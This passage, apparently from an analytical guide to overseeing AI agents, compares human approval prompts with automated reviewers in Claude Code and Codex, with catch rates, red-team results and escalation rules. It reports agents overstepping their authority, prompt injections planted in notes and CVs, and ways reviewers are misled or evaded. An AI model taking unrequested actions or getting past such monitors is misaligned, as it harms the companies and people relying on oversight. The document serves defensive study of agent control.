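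This is a reasonable account of how people work, but it doesn't show that interruptions prevent harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, though a model sorted the reasons and may have misclassified some. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also plays down the increase, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

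The survey by Wu and colleagues had similar results. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Those who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards.

Interrupting the agent works only if the user is watching and the harm happens slowly enough to stop. The bookkeeper could notice the agent saving invoices in the wrong folder and stop it after the third one, but a bank transfer can go through before she has read the screen.

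### Why smaller studies find higher catch rates

Two independent studies found that people catch far more than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action.

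Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, similar to the invoice agent's work, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy full invoice details into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request shows no sign of trouble. Some volunteers saw a conventional prompt, while others saw one that also included the user's original restriction and the file's history.

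| Study | Harmful requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

In the two smaller studies, harmful requests were common and judging requests was the participants' main job. Those studies ended after 12 or 18 requests, before much fatigue could set in. Anthropic's testers were busy with code and saw one dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 prompts. No study in the table varied only the frequency of harmful requests, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters. A real office would be closer to Anthropic's set-up, because harmful requests would be rare and the bookkeeper would have other work.

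The studies also differ in what they count as a miss. Yan counted every action outside the assigned task as overreach, but a user might welcome some of them. In the group asked to approve or reject each action, 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. Someone who knowingly approves a $12 travel insurance policy has authorised the purchase, so the approval isn't necessarily a mistake. Approving an obviously dangerous command is more clearly a mistake.

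In Yan's study, people who reviewed only the doubtful actions did not block more overreach than people who reviewed every action. A model passed 10 of the 18 actions to users in this second group, including all 7 overreach actions. The users blocked 53.9% of the overreach and approved the rest.

A third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were asked about. Including the actions their rules settled automatically, this group blocked only 39.6% of overreach. The groups differed in several ways, so Yan can't say why this one approved more. But an "ask" rule protects the company only if the person asked rejects the overreach.

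Evidence on whether more information helps is mixed. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the fuller prompt had a much higher catch rate than the conventional one, but it also raised refusals of legitimate requests from 8.3% to 14.2% and roughly doubled the median decision time, from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds. At that speed, 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes.

By contrast, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of presenting a computer-use agent's steps and found that people located errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The results may differ because of the tasks. Hossain and colleagues gave people a written restriction to check each request against, whereas people looking for errors in an agent's answers had subjective criteria that could change along the way.

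People are least likely to catch a problem when an attacker has manipulated their agent and they aren't looking for trouble. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate with help from an agent manipulated by a note hidden in a CV. Only 8.6% noticed any deception. Technical experts were often more susceptible, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. The study measured whether people noticed deception during a task, so the figure isn't directly comparable with a catch rate for approval prompts.

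Supervision seems to help against some hazards of working on a screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a paid extra selected by default. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for them when supervising an agent. But they avoided some manipulations without recognising them, so vigilance can't explain the whole benefit. They also concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which often made them miss actions.

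*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents, which found that the choice of strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

Actively checking an agent's work does not guarantee that people will catch a problem either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Confidence was a poor indicator in other studies too. Three-quarters of the participants in Li and colleagues' study felt able to perceive AI risks, and people in all three of Yan's groups reported a high degree of control, including the group that blocked the least.

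## Automated reviewers that stand in for a person

Because people miss so many harmful requests, some harnesses now send requests to a second model, an automated reviewer. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code in March 2026 as part of auto mode, and OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex.

### One action in auto mode

Suppose the invoice agent runs in Claude Code. It tries to copy the month's invoices to the company's shared drive, but the upload fails, so it requests a command that would put them on a public file-sharing site instead. Anthropic reports a real case much like this, in which the agent tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site. The request goes through up to six steps:

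1. The harness checks its permission rules. In this example, no rule matches.
2. The harness checks whether the action belongs to a category that needs no review. Reading and searching files does, and so does editing most files in the working folder. An upload doesn't, so the request goes to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, the harness runs the command at once. Here, it chooses to block.
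4. The reviewer gets the same material again, with an instruction to reason step by step. It checks the action against a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, then the user's own words. The upload matches a rule against sending company data outside, so the reviewer refuses it.
5. The harness returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and tells it to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent could retry the shared drive or tell the bookkeeper about the problem.
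6. After 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in the session, the harness pauses auto mode and asks the bookkeeper to decide.

In March, the harness ended any unattended run that reached the limit. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it now refuses the action and lets the agent carry on. The harness also refuses any action for which the reviewer returns no usable verdict, so this part of the system fails closed.

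A separate program scans what the agent reads. If a web page or file seems to contain planted instructions, the program adds a warning to the agent's context but doesn't remove the text. When the agent has given part of its task to a second agent, the reviewer also checks the second agent's work before the first agent reads the report. If the reviewer finds a problem, it also only issues a warning.

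The exemption for files in the working folder suits programmers better than bookkeepers. Anthropic justifies it by saying that programmers can check these edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. An accounts folder often has no version control. If the company keeps its ledger as a spreadsheet in the working folder, the agent could change a supplier's account number without any review. The company should keep the ledger elsewhere or write a deny rule for it.

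### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, and the agent's requests for action, except simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's explanations and tool results.

The harness removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. An agent trying to upload invoices might write that the bookkeeper had implicitly approved it earlier, and the reviewer might believe it. The harness also removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. The reviewer can often judge an action without these results. For example, if a web page tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger, the agent's request to send them looks wrong even to a reviewer that hasn't read the page.

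Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. When the reviewer saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell where the details of a request came from. If the agent asks to pay £340 into an account, those details may have come from the company's ledger or from a stranger's PDF, and the reviewer has seen neither. Systems that label data as trusted or untrusted handle this case, so auto mode can't replace them.

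Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts that the harness collects itself, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code is going to a public site. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent's description for these facts. A company can also add its own notes through code that runs after a tool returns a result. For the invoice agent, this code could compare each invoice with the ledger and add a note if the account numbers differ.

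### What counts as the user's permission

Anthropic's configuration guide describes four levels of rule for the reviewer. Hard denials always apply, whatever the user has said. Soft denials cover destructive actions that a user might want. A written exception or an explicit request from the user can lift a soft denial.

A request counts as explicit only if it describes the exact action. "Tidy up the old invoices" would not authorise the agent to delete a folder, while "delete the folder Invoices 2019" would. Such an approval normally covers one action. The rule against sending data outside the company is a hard denial, so the bookkeeper couldn't approve the public upload by typing that she agrees. She would have to leave auto mode or upload the files herself.

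Companies can add rules at each level in ordinary sentences, such as "Never send suppliers' bank details to anyone outside the company." This is much easier than writing patterns for shell commands, and a sentence can cover actions that no pattern would match. But the reviewer may misinterpret the sentence, and an employee can add an exception that overrides one of the company's soft denials. Anthropic therefore describes the combined rules as "not a hard policy boundary" and recommends ordinary deny rules for anything that must never happen.

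### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions before release. The first contained 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The second had 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third had 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Quick decision only | With the reasoning step |
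|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The reasoning step cuts wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000, but it also releases some harmful actions that the quick decision had stopped. That is probably a good trade for programming, where constant refusals would make the agent useless. It is a worse trade for supplier payments, where a wrong refusal usually means a phone call but a wrong approval can lose money. A harness builder could skip the reasoning step for payments and send every flagged payment to a person.

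The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is also the least certain. It comes from 9 misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overeager actions that somebody noticed, and the ones employees overlooked may be harder for a reviewer to catch too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program), the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which removes one chance to find out what the user meant.

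A miss rate applies to each attempt, so an agent that keeps trying has a better chance of getting through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 43% over three attempts and 84% over ten. Repeated attempts at the same goal resemble one another, so the real figures are probably lower, but the calculation shows why a limit on refusals is useful. It also suggests that Anthropic lost some protection when it stopped ending unattended runs at the limit.

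When overeager actions are rare, most refusals can be false alarms. If an agent took 10,000 harmless actions and 10 overeager ones, then at the March rates the reviewer would wrongly block about 40 and rightly block about 8. This is a good reason to return a refusal to the agent, which can try another way, instead of stopping the session. It also makes refusals hard to interpret. At a 0.4% false alarm rate, nearly 10% of sessions with 25 harmless actions would include at least one refusal. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal and takes this as evidence that the reviewer "is doing real work", but false alarms alone could produce that figure.

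### Apollo's retest and the flagged sessions

Anthropic has changed the reviewer since March, and it now runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, by default. In the later study with 1,053 testers, the reviewer missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer over two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, which Anthropic used to improve the reviewer. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

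The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch particular examples. The 7% slightly overstates the improvement, however, because it includes the attacks Anthropic had worked from. It also doesn't replace the 17%, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious and the 52 overeager actions were not. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that the pilot took place and that Anthropic acted on Apollo's recommendations, but it gives no rates, so the numbers come from Anthropic alone.

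Apollo's account is more useful on design problems, such as when the reviewer should step in. A reviewer that steps in when the agent writes a risky change will block a lot of work that would never have done harm, but one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to stop it. The invoice agent's reviewer, for example, could check each payment when it is drafted or only when it is released.

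Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than Apollo's test because users chose their own mode and the percentages leave out unflagged sessions.

Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode and 6 in each group do serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally harmful. Auto mode sessions might well attract more flags because they tend to run longer and contain more actions. The error could also go the other way, since a longer session gives the agent more chances to do harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, and without that number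 readers can't tell from the comparison which mode is safer.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's reviewer checks a narrower set of actions. When the agent asks to do something outside the Codex sandbox, such as connect to a blocked site, Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

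The two products also differ in what they show the reviewer.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that need review | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the working folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some calls to outside tools |
| What the agent has written | Removed | Visible messages included, hidden reasoning left out |
| Results from tools | Removed | Included if relevant |
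| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then the harness asks the user | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, then the harness stops the agent's turn |

Codex's reviewer sees tool results and can look things up, so it could check whether an account number appears in the ledger. But it also reads text where an attacker might have planted instructions. Neither company has published a test comparing the two choices across products, so it isn't clear which is better.

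*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system performed inside OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After 4 of those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user, so users faced 3 questions instead of 720.

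Auto-review also scored well in OpenAI's tests, approving 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This measures convenience more than safety, because some of those users may have approved without reading. On synthetic cases, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The 99.3% figure covers stolen secrets, uploads and running an attacker's code. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues say the additional misses were mostly not serious. Tampering with data is one of the main risks for an invoice agent, so a company should pay more attention to the 90.2% figure.

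In their own attack tests, Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect systems of this kind to offer firm guarantees. They also don't present Auto-review as protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

OpenAI also keeps a person involved when the agent works through the screen. Codex's requests to control desktop applications still go to the user, even with Auto-review on.

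### What outsiders have found

The most detailed outside study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much worse results for auto mode than Anthropic's tests did. It gave Claude Code 128 routine system administration requests, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer. The requests were legitimate, but many were vague about which items the user meant. A fixed policy determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

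The agent tried to make 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond the user's authority. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through (81.0%). Fifty-one of these were edits to files in the agent's working folder, which the reviewer did not check. The reviewer checked the other 91 unauthorised changes and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised changes it checked. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no permission checks.

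Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, often with similar names, whereas Anthropic's examples came from ordinary work. They also tested only one model, in an artificial environment, in April 2026. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since.

The study is still relevant to the invoice agent because accounts departments handle many near-identical items. Two invoices from Harlow Paper may differ only in their dates, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the ledger can't know which one the company has already paid. When requests involved more important systems, the study's reviewer blocked more changes of both kinds, authorised and unauthorised, without getting much better at telling them apart. It missed 74.7% of unauthorised changes, down from 88.1%, and wrongly blocked 34.8% of authorised ones,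 up from 9.2%.

Outside tests of prompt injection have produced conflicting results. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, recorded no successful attack on auto mode in 720 attempts. In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Willison (2026) considers one of the most credible in the field, reported an attack that usually succeeded. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that each version of the attack succeeded in three or four of five runs, for fifteen runs in total. That is too few to estimate a success rate, but it shows that prompt injection can get past auto mode. There seems to be less independent evidence on Codex's Auto-review, and Anthropic, a competitor, paid for the Trajectory Labs tests that included it.

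### From preview to default

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview for Team customers and recommended using it in isolated environments, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic announced in October that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

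Auto mode later became the default for business customers too, and interactive sessions now start in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which was checked against the product on November 12. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, where the harness refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or the developer's own code allows it. Sessions under Anthropic's configuration for American health privacy law also start in manual mode.

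The October change matters most for office work, because it extends auto mode to people who don't program. Anthropic used what it learned from testing to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but its published figures cover only Claude Code and don't measure how often the reviewer misses a bad payment or an email to the wrong person.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and some customers do. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each action when he works on live systems. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, and one engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at the health company Garner stops auto mode from approving messages to other people. An accounts department could similarly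 require a person to approve large payments and emails to suppliers.

### Is it still default-deny?

Auto mode can reasonably be called default-deny, even though it runs whatever its reviewer does not flag. Outside the exempt categories, an action needs a favourable verdict before it runs, and the harness refuses it if no verdict arrives. Manual mode works the same way, with a person giving the verdict, and few would deny that it is default-deny, even though people in Anthropic's study approved 86% of dangerous commands. On this view, auto mode only replaces a poor reviewer with a better one. Anthropic also instructs the automated reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

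One argument against the reviewer is that it looks first for a matching block rule, so an action that matches none can run even if nobody asked for it. The reviewer therefore works like a list of forbidden actions, and, as such lists do, this one has grown. It had more than 20 rules in March, and the current documentation describes about 45 kinds of blocked action, including several added in recent versions, though the two counts may not be comparable. Until Anthropic added each new entry, the reviewer had only its general instructions for judging that kind of action. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that nobody may notice what such a list leaves out.

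Willison objects to relying on AI for this protection at all, because the same request can get different answers. He wants a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on files and network access. When Anthropic changed its default, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11% of dangerous commands would still run and asked for more independent confirmation.

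The case against calling auto mode safe by default seems stronger. A system is safe by default if it prevents unauthorised actions that nobody foresaw, and auto mode prevents those only when the reviewer recognises them. Results from Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer often misses them when they look routine. Anthropic's choice of manual mode for unattended runs also supports this view, because the harness in those runs refuses any action that no one has approved.

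How safe an automated reviewer is depends largely on what the system blocks by default. Codex comes closer to default-deny because its sandbox blocks everything outside the boundary and the reviewer can only grant exceptions. A mistaken approval affects one action, and the boundary still applies to the next. But the reviewer approves about 99% of requests, so the boundary protects the company only as well as the reviewer judges them. Claude Code can work similarly with its sandbox on. The agent lists the sites a command needs, the reviewer judges the list together with the command, and the harness opens those sites for that command only.

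For the invoice agent, the company could let the reviewer block actions but not permit them. The eight permission rules would still refuse everything they don't list, and the reviewer would examine only what they allow, such as a £340 payment to a known supplier. If the reviewer missed a bad payment, the company would be no worse off than with the rules alone. Claude Code doesn't work this way by default, because an action that matches a narrow allow rule runs without review. A developer could add this kind of reviewer through Anthropic's development kit, which can run checking code before the rules. That code would call the reviewer and refuse the payment if the reviewer objects.

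## When to escalate to a person, and how to ask

Escalation means passing a decision from the agent or an automated reviewer to a person. An automated reviewer can handle most approvals, but some decisions still go to a person. Rule 5 of the invoice agent's policy sends the bookkeeper every payment over £500, and in Claude Code the harness asks the user after its reviewer has refused too many actions. Each escalation takes up someone's attention, so the company needs to know which questions are worth asking.

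### What a prompt is worth

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and *d* the chance that a human reviewer catches a harmful action. Let *c* be the loss from asking, which covers the reviewer's time, the interruption and the harmless actions the reviewer refuses by mistake.

If the harness runs the action without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, she stops a share *d* of the harmful actions, so the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), but the company also pays *c*. Asking is therefore better than not asking when

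*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action causes a $5,000 loss, the expected loss is $5 per action. A prompt that takes a minute to answer costs $0.50 at $30 an hour. Anthropic measured an overall catch rate of 13.6% among its testers, at which a prompt prevents $0.68 of loss on average and is worth its cost. After 50 or more prompts the catch rate was 5%, so a prompt would prevent only $0.25 of loss and wouldn't be worth it. The other inputs are illustrative, and a company would have to estimate its own.

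Rearranging the rule gives the smallest loss worth asking about, *c* / (*p* × *d*). The table keeps *p* at 0.001 and *c* at $0.50, and its catch rates come from the studies of human approval.

| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Smallest loss worth a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | $10,000 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | About $3,700 |
| 45.0% | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | About $1,100 |
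| 75.8% | Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | About $660 |

Rule 5's threshold of £500 looks low by this measure. At 50p a prompt, asking about a £500 payment is worth the cost only if *p* × *d* is more than 1 in 1,000. If the bookkeeper catches half the bad payments, that means more than 1 payment in 500 must be bad. A company with fewer bad payments than that should raise the threshold or improve its prompts.

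Adding prompts also lowers the catch rate for all of them. Suppose the harness prompts a person about 20 risky actions a day, each with an expected loss of $5. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the prompts prevent $13.60 of loss and cost $10. The company then adds prompts for 80 routine actions with an expected loss of $0.10 each, and the catch rate drops to 5%. All 100 prompts now prevent $5.40 of loss and cost $50.

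An automated reviewer reduces the value of a prompt further. If the reviewer blocks 89% of the harmful actions, *p* falls to about 0.00011 for the actions it allows. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the commands its reviewer missed. With the same $5,000 loss, asking a person about each action the reviewer allows would prevent about 3 cents of loss per prompt.

### When asking is not enough

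The rule tests whether asking is better than running the action unasked, not whether asking is safe enough. If the loss were $5 million instead of $5,000, a prompt with a 13.6% catch rate would prevent $680 of expected loss per action, so asking would pass the rule by a wide margin, but $4,320 would remain. The company should refuse such an action or reduce the possible loss with a hard limit, such as a cap at the bank.

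Refusing is better than asking when the benefit of letting the agent act is less than *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) + *c*. In the $5,000 example, this comes to $4.82, so the bookkeeper might as well make the payment herself if the agent would save her less than that in work. The comparison is rough, since she makes mistakes too.

Some losses can't be given a sensible price, such as the harm to the company and its staff if the agent sent the payroll files to a stranger. So the invoice agent's policy forbids it from opening those files at any time, and no prompt can lift the ban.

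The rule also treats each action as a single event. Horvitz's earlier work on when software should offer help used expected values in a similar way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Should Users Check?* that such models don't extend to long tasks, where one error spoils the steps that follow. They watched eight people supervise agents and found a common pattern. A person checks whether the work is right, looks back for the first error, corrects it and has the agent redo the rest. Their model places checks to minimise the total time this takes.

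In a test with 48 people, these intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. This result is about time and offers little evidence about irreversible harm. It applies well to the filing half of the invoice task. If the agent has misunderstood how the company names its files, the bookkeeper would rather find out after 5 invoices than after 60.

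### Five reasons to ask

A harness can't calculate *p* and *L* for every click, so it needs signs that stand in for them.

The first reason to escalate is that the action is hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers a browser agent released in January 2025, sorts tasks and actions by how severe the possible harm is and how easily someone could reverse it. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors, 8 of which a user could fix within minutes. The other 5 were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong food order.

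Calling an action "reversible" can be misleading, because undoing it may not undo all its effects. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), which classifies the effects of actions in mobile apps, distinguishes reversals that restore the original state from those that leave something behind, such as a notification or a confirmation email. If the agent marks a Harlow Paper invoice as disputed on the supplier portal and then clears the mark, the portal looks the same as before, but Harlow Paper may already have received an email about the dispute.

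That also affects people outside the company, which is a second reason to ask. They haven't agreed to risk the agent's mistakes, and the company can't correct their records. Money is a third reason, and the easiest to set a threshold for. Requests for new access are a fourth, because a new login or folder increases the harm the agent could do in every later step.

The last factor is ambiguity in the instruction. Ambiguity makes the action more likely to be wrong, but the bookkeeper is well placed to resolve it. She may be poor at spotting a dangerous shell command, but she knows whether "due" meant today or this month. Asking her once at the start can clarify the instruction for a whole batch of payments.

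The table applies these reasons to the invoice agent.

| Action | What counts for or against it | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Save an invoice in this month's folder | Easy to undo | Saves it |
| Pay a known supplier £340, due today | Money, but the ledger confirms the account, amount and date | Pays |
| Pay a known supplier £1,450, due today | Money that is hard to get back | Asks the bookkeeper |
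| Pay a second £340 invoice from one supplier in a week | Ambiguity, since it may be a duplicate | Asks the bookkeeper |
| Email a supplier about a missing invoice | Reaches an outsider | Saves a draft for the bookkeeper to send |
| Read a folder outside the supplier folder | New access | Refuses, and passes a request to the folder's owner |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Money, outsiders and a common route for fraud | Refuses; the bookkeeper phones the supplier and makes the change |

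The possible duplicate needs a new ask rule because rule 8 allows any payment that matches an unpaid invoice in the ledger. The draft email follows the suggestion in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) that systems prefer reversible versions of an action, such as drafts and dry runs. A draft is often better than a prompt because the bookkeeper can read and correct the actual message before it is sent.

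Users seem to want to approve similar kinds of actions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of a browser agent that can involve its user in several ways. Twelve people tried it on three tasks at once, including a pizza order. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Several also wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions when a task was vague, and two wanted it to group its questions into one interruption.

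### Who notices that a question is needed

OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask for confirmation before it finalised an action such as a purchase or an email, so whether it asked depended partly on the model. On 607 test tasks that needed confirmation, the model asked 92% of the time on average.

OpenAI also reports that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. This is close to the 92%, so it could be right only if users caught nearly every mistake the model asked them to confirm. If they caught 13.6%, the reduction would be about 12.5%. The true figure for Operator is probably between the two, because a wrong recipient is easier to notice than a dangerous command.

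OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a successor released that July, which could also run code and read a user's connected files. The agent asked the user in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. It asked more often before the most serious actions, at 100.0% for financial transactions and permission changes and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

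These scores are good for trained behaviour, but a company shouldn't rely on training when it can use a rule. The harness can check every payment and ask the user about any over £500, whatever the model has read. Magentic-UI combines the two methods. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The harness asks the user before "always" actions, such as uploading a file, and runs "never" actions, such as scrolling, without asking. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking, a language model decides whether to ask the user.

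Magentic-UI's instructions also tell the agent to do its best with other means before asking the user for help. This reduces interruptions, and the separate check on irreversible actions limits the danger. The instruction would still be risky in an accounts department, because an agent that must try every alternative before asking may try some that nobody authorised. The invoice agent should ask as soon as a refusal blocks its task.

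### Approving a whole plan

The agent can ask the bookkeeper to approve the whole task once instead of asking her twenty questions along the way. Before it pays anyone, it shows her a list of what it plans to do: save 14 invoices, make nine payments totalling £3,870, and leave out the invoice she is disputing. She can see the total, which separate prompts would not show, and she is more likely to notice four payments of £490 to one supplier when they are listed together.

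NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. Claude Code's users also seem to read plans more closely than individual approval requests.

In Magentic-UI, the plan is a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit before accepting. Seven of the 12 participants edited plans, mostly to add their own preferences. One said planning with the system was their favourite part of the interface for safety. But three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves.

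Mozannar and colleagues also tested how much help from a user improves an agent's performance, using a language model to simulate the user. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the agent completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had hints about the solution. The agent asked for help during the work in only 10% of tasks. Part of the gain did not come from these requests, since the simulated user gave the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. The results support having agents ask occasional questions, but they don't show that questions prevent harm, because the experiment measured task completion.

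A plan written in ordinary language only weakly limits what an agent does next. Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more in a step than its description covered, and an agent could change its approach within a step without returning to the user. A bookkeeper who approves "pay the invoices that are due" leaves most of the details open. The harness should turn her approval into a list of exact payments and treat anything else as a new request. The plan must also stay within the permission rules, so that a misleading plan can't get around a deny rule.

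### Handing over the keyboard

For some steps, it is better for the person to take over than to approve the system's action. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* explains that Operator asked its user to take over the browser to enter passwords or payment details. While the user had control, Operator did not collect or screenshot what they typed. Magentic-UI lets the user take control of the browser at any time, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then hand it back.

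When the bookkeeper takes control to enter the password herself, it stays out of the model's context, where planted text might lead the agent to send it somewhere. Once the agent has control again, it can still do whatever the login allows, so she should either sign in to the agent's restricted account or keep control until she has finished and signed out.

The harness must also make sure that the employee types her password into the real sign-in page and not into the chat. NIST warns that agents can use requests for more information to collect passwords from users, and notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a specific warning against using its question feature for sensitive information. An employee who is used to answering an agent's questions may also answer one that asks for her password.

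For payments, OpenAI went further than a handover and trained its models to refuse. Operator's model refused banking transactions in 94% of synthetic tests, and the newer ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, 89% of the time. The newer model therefore failed to refuse about one request in nine, which is a reason to put the hard limit at the bank or in the harness.

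### Watching the agent work

On sensitive sites, OpenAI's agents used a "watch mode" that paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. Operator used it on sites such as email services. In ChatGPT agent, it came on when the browser was in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task.

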